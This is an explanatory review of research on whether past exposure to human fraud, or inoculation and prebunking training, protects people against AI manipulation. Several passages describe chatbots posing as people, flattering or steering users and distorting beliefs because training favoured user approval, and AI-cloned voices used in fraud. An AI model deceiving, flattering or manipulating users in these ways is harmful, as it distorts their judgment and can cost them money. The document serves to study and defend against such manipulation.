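# Can prior exposure to human deception protect people against AI manipulation?

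## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system, or by a person using one, that works through deception or by exploiting weaknesses in judgment. Examples include a chatbot that poses as a lonely engineer on a dating site and a criminal who uses a clone of a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money. People impersonated lovers and relatives for gain long before computers existed, and most adults know something about these scams, either as victims or because a school, a bank or an employer taught them the usual tricks. The question is whether that knowledge also protects them when the deception comes from an AI system or a person using one.

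The more hopeful of two competing expectations is that a person who has fallen for a deception becomes wary. Psychologists have long assumed that a warning alone has a similar effect. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that persuasion researchers usually don't tell participants about the coming message, partly because they expect a warning to weaken its effect, and that programmes preparing teenagers to "say no" to drugs rest on the same idea. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, makes a stronger claim about AI, that a student who has been fooled by a chatbot's invented fact will resist better than one who has only heard that chatbots invent facts. Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, bases the claim on theory and classroom observation and acknowledges that nobody has tested it with AI.

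Prior exposure to deception may instead leave people wrongly confident that they will spot the next attempt. Someone who saw through one trick only after it harmed them may conclude that they now know how tricks work. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, describe a related general tendency called optimism bias, in which people think bad things are more likely to happen to others and exaggerate their own control over events. The equivalent for deception is the illusion of invulnerability, the belief that deceptive persuasion works on others but not on oneself.

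No published study appears to have measured how known victims of human deception fare against AI manipulation. The existing studies test only part of the question, so it matters what kind of exposure, AI and measure each one used.

### Two kinds of exposure, three kinds of encounter

Lived exposure means having been the target or victim of a real deception. Taught exposure means having encountered deception in a safe setting, through a demonstration, a warning or a training exercise. The most minimal form of taught exposure is forewarning, which means telling people in advance that someone may try to influence or deceive them.

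Researchers can assign taught exposure at random and compare people who got it with people who did not, but they cannot ethically defraud people at random. Fraud victims may have differed from other people before the fraud, for example in loneliness or in how many strangers they talk to online, and those differences remain afterwards. If victims later do worse than non-victims, the fraud may have harmed them, or whatever exposed them to it may still make them vulnerable. The cleanest experiments therefore tend to study taught exposure, which is milder than being defrauded.

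AI manipulation also comes in several forms, and the target's task differs among them. In one, an AI poses as a person, and the target mainly has to notice that the partner is not who it appears to be. Experience with human impostors looks relevant, since both kinds of impostor have to build trust under a false identity.

When a chatbot argues one side, a user who knows it is an AI may still not notice that it is selecting facts, flattering or steering. Every sentence it produces could be true, and there may be no one who intends to deceive the user. Komissarov stresses that a chatbot can distort a user's judgment simply because its developers trained it towards answers that users approve of. Someone who has learned to ask whether a person is lying will therefore find that the question hardly applies here.

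In another kind of case, a criminal makes messages, voices or images with AI and sends them to the victim. The fraud still relies on a story and a request for money, and only the materials have improved. Lessons from earlier frauds should carry over best to these cases, provided they were about the story and the request.

### McGuire's inoculation experiments

Most teaching that exposes people to manipulation borrows from a theory that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, began by observing that people avoid arguments against their beliefs. A belief that everyone shares therefore develops as if in a germ-free room, and its holders are confident but have never practised defending it.

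The remedy was inoculation, which builds resistance to persuasion with a warning and a weakened, refuted example of the attack. The procedure relies on threat and refutation. Threat is the sense that one's position is vulnerable after all, which McGuire called the procedure's "shock value". In the refutation, the person reads a counterargument together with the reasons it fails. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) reviews later research on threat. Either an explicit warning or a refuted argument can produce threat, but when a message contains both, most of it comes from the warning. People need to feel enough threat to start thinking, but more threat beyond that point seems to add little resistance.

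McGuire tested 168 students at the University of Illinois on four health beliefs that students then took for granted, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. The students, who thought they were taking a test of analytic ability, read passages of about 600 words and underlined the key points. A refutational passage raised two objections, for example that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and answered them in detail. A supportive passage gave only reasons for the belief. The attack was another passage that developed two objections at full strength in an authoritative tone. For some students these were the objections they had just seen refuted, and for others they were new. Students then rated their belief on a 15-point scale.

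| What the students read | Mean belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| No passage on the topic | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive passage, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supportive passage, then attack with new arguments | 11.25 |

Refuting arguments in advance protected students almost completely against those arguments, but not against new ones. This counts against the claim that made the theory famous, that inoculation extends to arguments the person never saw. Two earlier studies in McGuire's series had found such protection. McGuire noticed that one had left two days between the defence and the attack and the other seven, whereas here the attack followed immediately. He proposed that refutation protects against new arguments by prompting people to look for reasons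 of their own, which takes time, and that this protection should first grow and then fade as the motivation wears off. The last row of the table fits this account, because there the supportive passage gave students the reasons they had not had time to find. Later evidence supports the broad claim better, as Komissarov cites a meta-analysis in which resistance extended to counterarguments that the treatment had not addressed.

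McGuire also found that the supportive passage strengthened belief more than any other treatment before an attack, to 13.48, but protected it least when the attack came. He concluded that a defence's immediate boost to belief is a poor predictor of the resistance it confers. Graduates' confidence after a fraud-awareness course may likewise be a poor measure of how well the course protects them.

The basic effect has been replicated, but at a smaller size. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first experiment of the series with 679 students at Dutch universities, attacking two widely shared beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated students and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. Inoculated students still lost almost two thirds as much belief as untreated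 students. For one of the two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics, the inoculated and untreated groups did not differ reliably.

### Where a real fraud departs from the vaccine

Lived exposure to human deception differs in several ways from childhood chickenpox, where one infection usually protects against later ones.

The first problem is that a successful fraud is too strong a dose, since by definition it overwhelmed its victim's defences. In another paper of the series, McGuire specified an exposure that "stimulates—without overcoming" the person's defences, and Compton repeats that it must be weak enough not to overwhelm them.

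The refutation is often missing too. A victim may learn that the money is gone but not which tactics won their trust, and some never find out that they were deceived. People are even less likely to discover that a chatbot deceived them. Komissarov reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found that users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. People who enjoyed a conversation have little reason to re-examine it.

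McGuire also tested refutation after the attack, as a bank's fraud team or a relative might supply it. When students read the attack first and then a refutation of the same arguments, belief recovered to 12.31, about as good as with refutation in advance. When the refutation dealt with other arguments, belief stayed at 9.62. So a later explanation can repair a belief if it addresses what persuaded the person, but it seems less good at preparing people for the next attack. In *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009) exposed people to more than one attack and found that refutation beforehand protected their attitudes better than repair afterwards, although even that protection weakened somewhat with the additional attack.

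The body also makes antibodies automatically, whereas producing a counterargument takes effort and some idea of what to say. Compton considers it an open question how automatic the response to threat is.

The deepest difference is in what the treatment protects. McGuire defended beliefs that people already held, whereas a target of fraud usually needs to recognise a new approach as deceptive and decline it. Fransen and colleagues argue that modern lessons in manipulation techniques teach recognition, which is a different process from strengthening a belief, and that recognising a message as misleading may not stop it from having an effect. McGuire's procedure also does not require the protected belief to be true, so a fraudster can follow it exactly by telling a victim, "your bank will call this a scam, and here is why the bank is wrong".

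The students had no choice about reading the attack, which was a factual text from an impersonal source, so McGuire thought it risky to generalise the results to attacks that people expose themselves to voluntarily or that come from friends. Both descriptions fit an online romance and, for many users, a long conversation with a chatbot.

### What could carry over

Transfer means applying a lesson learned in one situation to another. It is near when the situations are similar and far when they are not. A man who lost money to a fake parcel-delivery text and then ignores a fake text from his bank shows near transfer. If he also notices that a chatbot has given him only the arguments for one candidate, that is far transfer. Even McGuire's "new" arguments tested only near transfer, since they attacked the same belief in the same format within the same two hours.

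Some lessons from human deception have a fair chance of applying to AI manipulation. One is suspicion of intent, since asking what the other party stands to gain works on any message that ends in a request. Knowledge of techniques such as urgency, secrecy and flattery should also help wherever those techniques recur. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh report that people's understanding of advertisers' tactics grows with age and exposure to marketing, which is everyday evidence that people can learn from exposure. They also report that people may generalise from one bad experience to a sweeping judgement such as "all advertising is untruthful".

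Habits of checking seem more reliable than either. A parent who gets a call that sounds like their daughter can hang up and ring her usual number without having to judge whether the voice was real. The check is just as useful when the imitation is good, because it brings in evidence that the deceiver does not control.

Other lessons may not help against AI, and may even make people easier to deceive. Many people learned to catch human fraudsters by their clumsy language, by stories that changed from week to week, or by slow replies from someone dealing with many victims at once. A language model writes fluently, answers within seconds at any hour, and can keep its story consistent if it has a record of the conversation. A person who believes that scammers write badly will take good writing as a sign of honesty, and will then be easier for AI to deceive than someone who never learned the rule.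 This would be negative transfer, and it could make the more pessimistic expectation come true even if the victim isn't vain.

### Telling discernment from suspicion

If people flag more scams after a training course, they may have become better at telling scams from genuine messages (discernment) or more likely to call any message a scam (a shift in response bias). A test that contains only scams cannot distinguish between the two. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, make this criticism of misinformation research, where some measures count only the false items people spot and not the accurate ones they wrongly reject.

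Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to separate them. Each message gives the reader some impression of fishiness. Scams give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the reader has to choose a level of fishiness above which to flag. Discernment is the distance between the averages of the two sets. Response bias is where the reader puts the threshold. Researchers estimate both from two figures, the hit rate (the share of scams that the person flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine messages that the person flags):

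d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell scams from genuine messages at all. The value of c is positive when the person is reluctant to flag messages and negative when they flag them readily.

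In an invented example, a person flags 60% of scams and 20% of genuine messages before training. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, d′ is about 1.10. Here are the same person's results after two different courses.

| | Scams flagged | Genuine messages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After course A | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After course B | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 |

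On a test made up only of scams, course A produces a higher score than course B, 80% to 75%. But course A only shifted people's threshold for calling a message a scam. It left d′, which measures how well they tell scams from genuine messages, unchanged, whereas course B improved that ability.

The gap widens outside the laboratory, where scams are a small minority. If 10 of 1,000 messages are scams, the graduate of course A catches 8 and wrongly flags 396 genuine messages, twice as many as before training. The graduate of course B catches 7 or 8 and wrongly flags about 149.

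Simple accuracy cannot replace the two measures. In a memory test described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one participant correctly recognises 84% of old faces and mistakes 16% of new ones for old, while another scores 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. They differ only in how readily they answer "old". Researchers already disagree about whether prebunking, which is inoculation against misinformation before people meet it, improves discrimination or shifts bias. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that two prebunking games mainly made players call more news false, including true items. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found better discrimination without added bias.

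More suspicion is sensible if a missed scam costs someone their savings and a false alarm only means making a phone call, so course A may have helped its graduate. But greater suspicion also leads people to ignore real bank alerts and rebuff honest strangers, and it offers no special help against a deception good enough to pass for the real thing.

The method works well for a set of separate messages, each clearly genuine or clearly fake. It suits a months-long romance scam less well, because the victim repeatedly judges the same partner while their feelings change. When an openly identified chatbot argues one side of an issue, there may be no false item to flag. Researchers then have to measure how far people's opinions move. The counterpart of the false-alarm rate is whether the same people also stop listening to arguments that should persuade them.

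## Prebunking trials against online misinformation

McGuire's students learned to defend one belief at a time, which is little help to someone who cannot predict the topic of the next false claim. Prebunking researchers have therefore largely moved from refuting particular pieces of misinformation to teaching people the methods that misleading messages use. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) calls the first approach issue-based inoculation and the second technique-based inoculation.

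The reason for the change is largely practical. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) points out that it can be hard to establish what is a fact, especially in politics, but that different pieces of misinformation often rely on the same devices. A teacher can therefore prepare a lesson on scapegoating without knowing who the next target will be. This also makes the trials relevant to AI manipulation, since nobody can list in advance what a chatbot or a cloned voice will say.

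The drawback is that a manipulation technique is only a rough sign of falsehood, since true claims sometimes use overly emotional language and false ones are sometimes made in calm language.

### What people see in the game and the videos

The best-known treatment is Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes the player's role as a creator of fake news who has to gather followers while keeping some credibility. Two meters show how each story the player chooses to spread affects followers and credibility, and the player loses if credibility reaches zero. To win, the player has to earn badges for using six strategies: impersonating people, emotional language, polarising groups, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!,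 a related five-minute game, applies three strategies to COVID-19. People have played Bad News over a million times. It lets them see deception from the deceiver's side, which victims of real fraud rarely do.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five animated videos of about 90 seconds each with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each video covers one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (offering two options when there are more), scapegoating, or ad hominem attacks, which target the person making an argument. It starts with a warning, explains what is wrong with the technique and then shows a harmless example. The video on incoherence uses a scene from the cartoon series *Family Guy*. The researchers kept the examples funny, fictitious and free of politics so that viewers of any party would have no reason to get defensive.

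### Recognising, trusting and sharing

Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested the videos in six online experiments with 6,464 Americans. Some participants watched one of the videos and the rest watched a control video about freezer burn. Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in either a manipulative version or a neutral version of similar content and length, so the researchers could tell whether people had started to distrust everything. Participants rated whether each post used the technique, how confident they were in that judgment, how trustworthy the post was and whether they would share it.

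The table gives the results of the first five experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups measured in standard deviations. The confidence column covers manipulative posts only. The other columns show how much better viewers distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Confidence | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
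| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ad hominem | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The four smallest figures are not statistically significant. For every video, the effect on willingness to share is less than half the effect on recognition. So people improved more at recognizing the trick than at distrusting posts that used it, and their willingness to share changed least. A repeat of the emotional-language experiment a year later produced larger effects, again largest for recognition (0.67), followed by trust (0.44) and willingness to share (0.34).

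Viewers' confidence rose for four of the five videos. Their recognition also improved, so the added confidence had some basis and was not the illusion of invulnerability. But larger gains in recognition did not consistently come with larger gains in confidence. The incoherence video produced the second-largest gain in recognition but almost no gain in confidence, while the scapegoating video produced the smallest gain in recognition and still made viewers noticeably more confident.

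### Two tests on real platforms

Roozenbeek and colleagues then showed two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements to American adults who had recently watched at least one political or news video. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one question, which asked them to choose which of four answers named the technique used in a headline. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing at all.

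The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen a video. The median delay between video and question was 18.4 hours. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than the comparison group. The effect size was 0.09 in Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions. This was just below 0.10, which the team had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. When about half of people answer correctly, an h of 0.09 is a gap of four or five percentage points. The effect was 0.13 for the false-dichotomy video and 0.05 for the emotional-language video. Effects for single headlines ranged from 0.01 to 0.21.

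All six headlines used a technique from the videos, so the trial cannot show whether viewers also started to see manipulation in harmless headlines. Having viewers choose between techniques helps a little, because general suspicion alone is not enough to identify the right one. Still, someone who heard the phrase "false dichotomy" yesterday may pick it today because it sounds familiar.

A more recent trial found a much larger effect. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. It warned them about emotional manipulation, using the example of a fake headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer. One to ten days later, a poll in the same feed showed users a made-up headline and asked whether it was fearmongering or a false dilemma.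 Each group gave 403 answers, and 59.6% of those from the treated group correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% from the control group. Treated users were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more, though very few in either group did (0.31% against 0.11%).

A gap of 21 percentage points is surprising for a 19-second advertisement, given that longer videos on YouTube produced about a quarter of that. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month, with users born in April, July and October as the control group. That substitute seems harmless, but the researchers polled only those treated users who had watched at least half the advertisement, roughly 12% of the people it reached, while control users had no viewing requirement. People who watch an advertisement about manipulation are probably more interested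 in the subject than people who swipe past it, and some of the 21 points may come from that difference. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The YouTube trial shares it, since users could skip the videos and most did.

The other reason is that the Instagram result depends on one headline with two possible answers. Most control users got it wrong, which is worse than chance, so the headline must have looked like a false dilemma to many untrained readers. On YouTube, the effect ranged from none to respectable depending on the headline, so a single headline could easily give a figure far from the average.

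### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham shaped much of the current dispute over suspicion by reanalysing data from five published papers on the games Go Viral! and Bad News, in which people had rated true and false news items before and after playing. The original researchers had mostly compared average ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead used a version of signal detection suited to rating scales to separate discrimination from response bias.

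Their discrimination score can be read as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Their bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means people are more inclined to call items false. The table shows some of their results from before and after play.

| Group | Discrimination | Readiness to call items false |
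|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 online players | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 players in a controlled trial | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Tetris, 102 players in the same trial | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, harder set of items | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| Bad News, easier set of items | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| Go Viral!, 1,771 online players | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

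The 13,564 online players came to distrust the false items, while their trust in the true ones barely changed. But the true items were probably too well known to test whether the game makes people doubt real news. They were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that the United Kingdom would leave the European Union, both of which had been in the news for months. The false items were more obscure, such as a delay to the eighth season of *Game of Thrones* over a pay dispute.

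In the controlled trial, the true items were about as obscure as the false ones. One true item was that overnight television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Players of Bad News trusted both true and false news less, and did not reliably get better at telling them apart. The original paper had analysed only the false items and reported a clear success.

The argument about test items is strong, because a trial cannot detect added suspicion if its true items are too famous to doubt. The title's broader claim, that the games do not improve discrimination, has weaker support. Across all the data that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analysed, discrimination rose by between 0 and 0.03 in the groups that played one of the games and changed by between −0.01 and +0.02 in control groups. A small real benefit would produce roughly this pattern in samples too small to confirm it, especially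 when some of the trials had only two or three true items. Settling whether the games improve discrimination would take far more data.

Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants in total. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, without adding response bias.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter essay on the dispute, Stafford finds this persuasive, with the reservation that all 33 experiments came from the research group that developed the treatments. Pooling the experiments would not remove a flaw they all share. Stafford suggests, for example, that if the false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, participants could learn to spot those signs and do well in all 33 experiments without getting any better at judging real news. Stafford also cites an independent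 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found that participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

Prebunking probably makes people slightly better at telling true messages from false ones, at least when the false ones carry the signs that people have learned to look for. It is less clear whether prebunking also makes people more suspicious, because the pooled result and the critics' reanalysis disagree, and the effect seems to depend on how hard the true items are to recognize. A competent AI deception looks much like an honest message, so it resembles the obscure items, on which players of Bad News became more distrustful without reliably becoming more accurate.

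### Seeing the trick and being moved by it anyway

Recognising a technique, disbelieving a claim and acting differently are separate outcomes. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues tested the first two, along with what people choose to read, in one experiment.

Half of the 3,007 American participants read about "fake experts", people presented as authorities on a subject in which they have no real expertise. The text explained how the tobacco industry had used them to cast doubt on the risks of smoking, and warned that others now use them to mislead people about climate change and genetically modified food. The other half read about an airline. Everyone then saw four headlines on each of the two topics, two citing reliable experts and two citing unreliable ones, and picked one they would click on.

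Inoculation raised the share of people who picked a reliable headline from 63.6% to 73.4% on climate and from 57.3% to 61.3% on modified food. Almost all of the change came from avoiding the unreliable headlines. Inoculated people were generally no keener on the reliable ones, and they trusted one of them less than the control group did. That headline truthfully stated that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suspect that readers took the laureates for fake experts. If so, readers applied the lesson reasonably, since a prize in physics does not make anyone an authority on food, but it led them to doubt a true claim.

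Next, every participant read a misleading article about one of the two topics. Both articles reported petitions by supposed experts, the technique that the inoculated half had just read about. Among people without inoculation, reading an article lowered the accuracy of beliefs on its topic by 0.087 points on a four-point scale for climate and 0.115 for modified food. Among inoculated people, the losses were 0.054 and 0.064. These losses are around two fifths smaller, but the difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that inoculation protected people who read the article, though it does not rule out partial protection.

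At the end of the study, 92.8% of the inoculated participants correctly named fake experts as the tobacco industry's tactic, but knowing this did not stop an article that used the tactic from changing their minds. Inoculation helped earlier, when people could still decide what to read. That would be valuable against fraud, since people can't be persuaded by a message they never open, but it does less for someone who is already deep in conversation with the manipulator.

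There is even less evidence on what people actually do. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X), targeting one group of users with the emotional-language video and another with an unrelated video. They drew both groups from followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They examined what these users posted and shared, and found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sites.

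This result is very weak evidence about the video's effect, though. Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the people on the lists and filled the rest of the audience with similar users it chose itself. About a quarter of the targeted users watched. At most 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed could have seen the video, and nobody knows which ones. The researchers could find significant effects, sometimes in opposite directions, depending on whether they compared the hours or the days around the start of the campaign. They sensibly treat these effects as noise.

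They argue that sharing may be hard to change because, according to earlier research, most people who share misinformation do so out of partisanship or habit, and a lesson in spotting tricks affects neither. Targets of fraud usually want to avoid losing money, so they have a strong reason to act on the tricks they notice. Weak effects of prebunking on sharing therefore do not necessarily mean weak effects on whether people fall for scams.

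Trials in simulated feeds, a middle ground between surveys and real platforms, have had mixed results. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in the United Kingdom on a mock social media site. Inoculation reduced engagement with these posts more than labelling them as false did. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They note that inoculation clearly helps when researchers ask people directly about a technique, but question whether people also detect it spontaneously while scrolling. In most trials, the test question itself tells people to look for manipulation, a reminder that real manipulators don't provide.

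### How long the lesson lasts

Most of these measurements were made within minutes of the lesson, and the YouTube question came within a day. These intervals are short compared with the months or years that may pass between a person's encounters with fraud.

Estimates of how quickly the effect fades vary widely. In the Twitter study, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the benefit of the emotional-language video faded within 48 hours, even for recognition, and they estimate that the effects of games and quizzes last several days to several weeks. The largest investigation, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025), followed 11,759 people across five experiments, according to Faunalytics' summary, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. Maertens and colleagues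 found that texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, whereas the game's effect seemed to fade sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the effect last longer.

McGuire had expected resistance to fade as people lost the motivation to defend themselves. If forgetting is the main cause instead, frightening people again will do less than reminding them what the technique looks like. Van der Linden and colleagues add, from earlier work by Maertens and colleagues, that short lessons on a single technique protect people for longer than broad ones, apparently because they are easier to remember. The short lessons cover less, however. A vivid experience of being cheated would then not be enough for lasting protection if the victim remembers the loss and not the technique.

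The Instagram trial seems to contradict the evidence that such lessons fade. Five months after the advertisement, 66.4% of treated users and 44.0% of control users answered the poll correctly, so the gap had not shrunk. But those who answered were probably different people from before, and far fewer treated users responded than control users (244 against 432). The pattern could come from a lesson that never faded or from a permanent difference between people who watch advertisements about manipulation and people who don't. Because similar lessons fade so fast elsewhere, the second explanation deserves at least as much weight.

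### New examples of familiar tricks

The trials do show some transfer. In the video experiments, the test posts dealt with different topics from the videos, so participants had to recognise a technique in material they had never seen. Roozenbeek and colleagues recruited 2,188 people through the Bad News website and found that the game protected players against real misinformation that had gone viral, as well as against examples invented by researchers.

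This is still near transfer, because the test messages used the techniques that people had just learned. There is less evidence about techniques they weren't taught. The study of the five videos could not test for this, but it cites an experiment by Lewandowsky and Yesilada in which inoculation videos produced resistance to both Islamist and Islamophobic messages. That result is encouraging, although propaganda from opposite sides may well use similar methods.

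The test format limits these trials more than the choice of techniques does. With few exceptions, participants judged finished posts or headlines, one at a time, from sources they had no relationship with. In the video experiments, the researchers blacked out names and profile pictures. Each post showed its technique within a sentence or two and didn't change in response to the reader. By contrast, a chatbot can spread manipulation over fifty messages, none of which would look suspicious as a headline, and if an emotional appeal fails, it can try flattery in its next reply. The user also gets no test question asking which of four techniques they have just seen.

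## An experiment that showed people they had been fooled

Chun and colleagues taught people about fake experts, and almost all of them could name the tactic afterwards, yet an article that used it still shifted their beliefs. Perhaps people think such lessons apply to others and not to themselves. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tested a similar idea in *Dispelling the illusion of invulnerability*, which describes three experiments with American students on advertisements that use an expert's authority to sell a product.

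### A rule for judging authorities

The students learned to check whether the authority in an advertisement was real and whether that person was an expert on the product for sale. An appeal had to pass both tests to count as legitimate. An actor in a white coat fails the first test, while a heart surgeon who recommends a car passes it but fails the second.

In Study 1, students who had this lesson found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive than students without the lesson did, and advertisements with legitimate authorities more persuasive. A general rise in suspicion would have made both kinds less persuasive, so the students seem to have become better at telling them apart. In the controlled trial of Bad News, by contrast, players came to trust both true and false news less. The type of lesson may explain the difference, since the authority rule describes both honest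 and dishonest appeals, whereas Bad News players spend their time making fake news.

A rule that increases trust in whatever passes it can also help a deceiver. Suppose someone uses AI to fake a video of a real cardiologist recommending a heart drug. The video passes both tests because the cardiologist is a real authority and an expert on the product. If the result of Study 1 applied here, a viewer who knew the rule would trust the video more than an untrained viewer would.

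In Study 2, Sagarin and colleagues made the test harder by having the students judge examples that were not in the lesson, days later and outside the laboratory. The students still showed resistance. The setting matters because people outside a laboratory are less likely to guess what the researchers want them to notice.

This is still near transfer, since both the lesson and the test dealt with authorities in advertisements. The rule would be little help to someone a chatbot has flattered for a month, because no authority figure appears.

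### Being told and being shown

A student can accept the rule and still think that only other people need it, as many people do about scams. Fletcher and Pessanha's *Cracking the Invulnerability Illusion* (2016) surveyed 2,021 adults in the United States and Canada for the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 83% said that others were more likely to be scammed than they were. Most also pictured the typical victim as over 65, poorly educated and of low intelligence. But the respondents who had lost money to a scam in the past year were younger than the sample as a whole and more likely to be highly educated.

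The 83% figure probably overstates the illusion. The question made respondents choose between themselves and everybody else, and some of them were at lower risk than average. But 83% of people cannot all be safer than the typical person, so many of them must have been wrong if they were comparing themselves with the typical person.

Study 3 compared two ways of countering this belief. Some students only read that people like them were vulnerable to such advertisements. Others first looked at an advertisement with a fake authority and wrote down how convincing they found it. They were then told to look back at their answers, and that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. The demonstration produced the strongest resistance to illegitimate appeals, and the statement alone had much less effect.

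Most people are willing to make an exception for themselves when they hear a general statement about people. It is harder to do that when the evidence is an answer they wrote by hand five minutes earlier. This is a problem for one of Fletcher and Pessanha's recommendations, to tell the stories of victims from all walks of life so that audiences will think it could happen to them too. Such stories may correct the stereotype of the elderly, gullible victim, but audiences can still exempt themselves because the stories are about other people.

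The demonstration may also have worked because it gave students practice with feedback, by having them commit to a judgment and then showing them that it was wrong. Such practice helps people learn many things that have nothing to do with vulnerability. The procedure depends on people falling for the sample advertisement. A student who found it unconvincing learned nothing about being vulnerable, and may have come away more confident.

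Sagarin and colleagues concluded that a lesson in resistance must lead people to believe both that the source is trying to influence them by unfair means (perceived manipulative intent) and that those means work on them (perceived personal vulnerability). People have no reason to resist if they see nothing unfair, or to make an effort if they feel immune.

Komissarov claims that students learn more from being fooled by a chatbot than from hearing about its errors, which is much like the idea behind Study 3. But a chatbot that invents a fact usually has no intent to deceive, so the student would learn that they can be fooled, but not that someone is trying to fool them. The lesson in Study 3 taught both, so the study doesn't show whether the first is enough on its own.

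### What a victim might conclude

A real fraud seems to give victims strong evidence both that someone meant to deceive them and that they were vulnerable. Once they know what happened, they can hardly doubt the intent, and an empty bank account is stronger proof of vulnerability than a mark on a questionnaire.

Sagarin and colleagues gave students a rule for telling bad appeals from good ones, and the students sensed manipulative intent in every appeal that broke it. Fraud victims get no such rule, and may see that intent only in the person who took their money. The feedback also tends to come late. By the time the money is gone, victims may not remember how convincing the first phone call seemed, and they have had time to find other explanations, such as illness, grief or bad luck. The stereotype Fletcher and Pessanha describe, that only foolish people fall for scams, may make this worse,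 because it gives victims who know they aren't foolish a reason to treat their own case as a freak event.

A woman who gave her bank card to a man posing as a bank official might conclude that she can be fooled. That should also make her more careful with an online suitor, an investment app or a call in her grandson's voice, but she may not get better at telling whether any of them is genuine. Without a rule for doing so, she will probably just become more suspicious of all of them (a shift in response bias), unless she makes a habit of checking.

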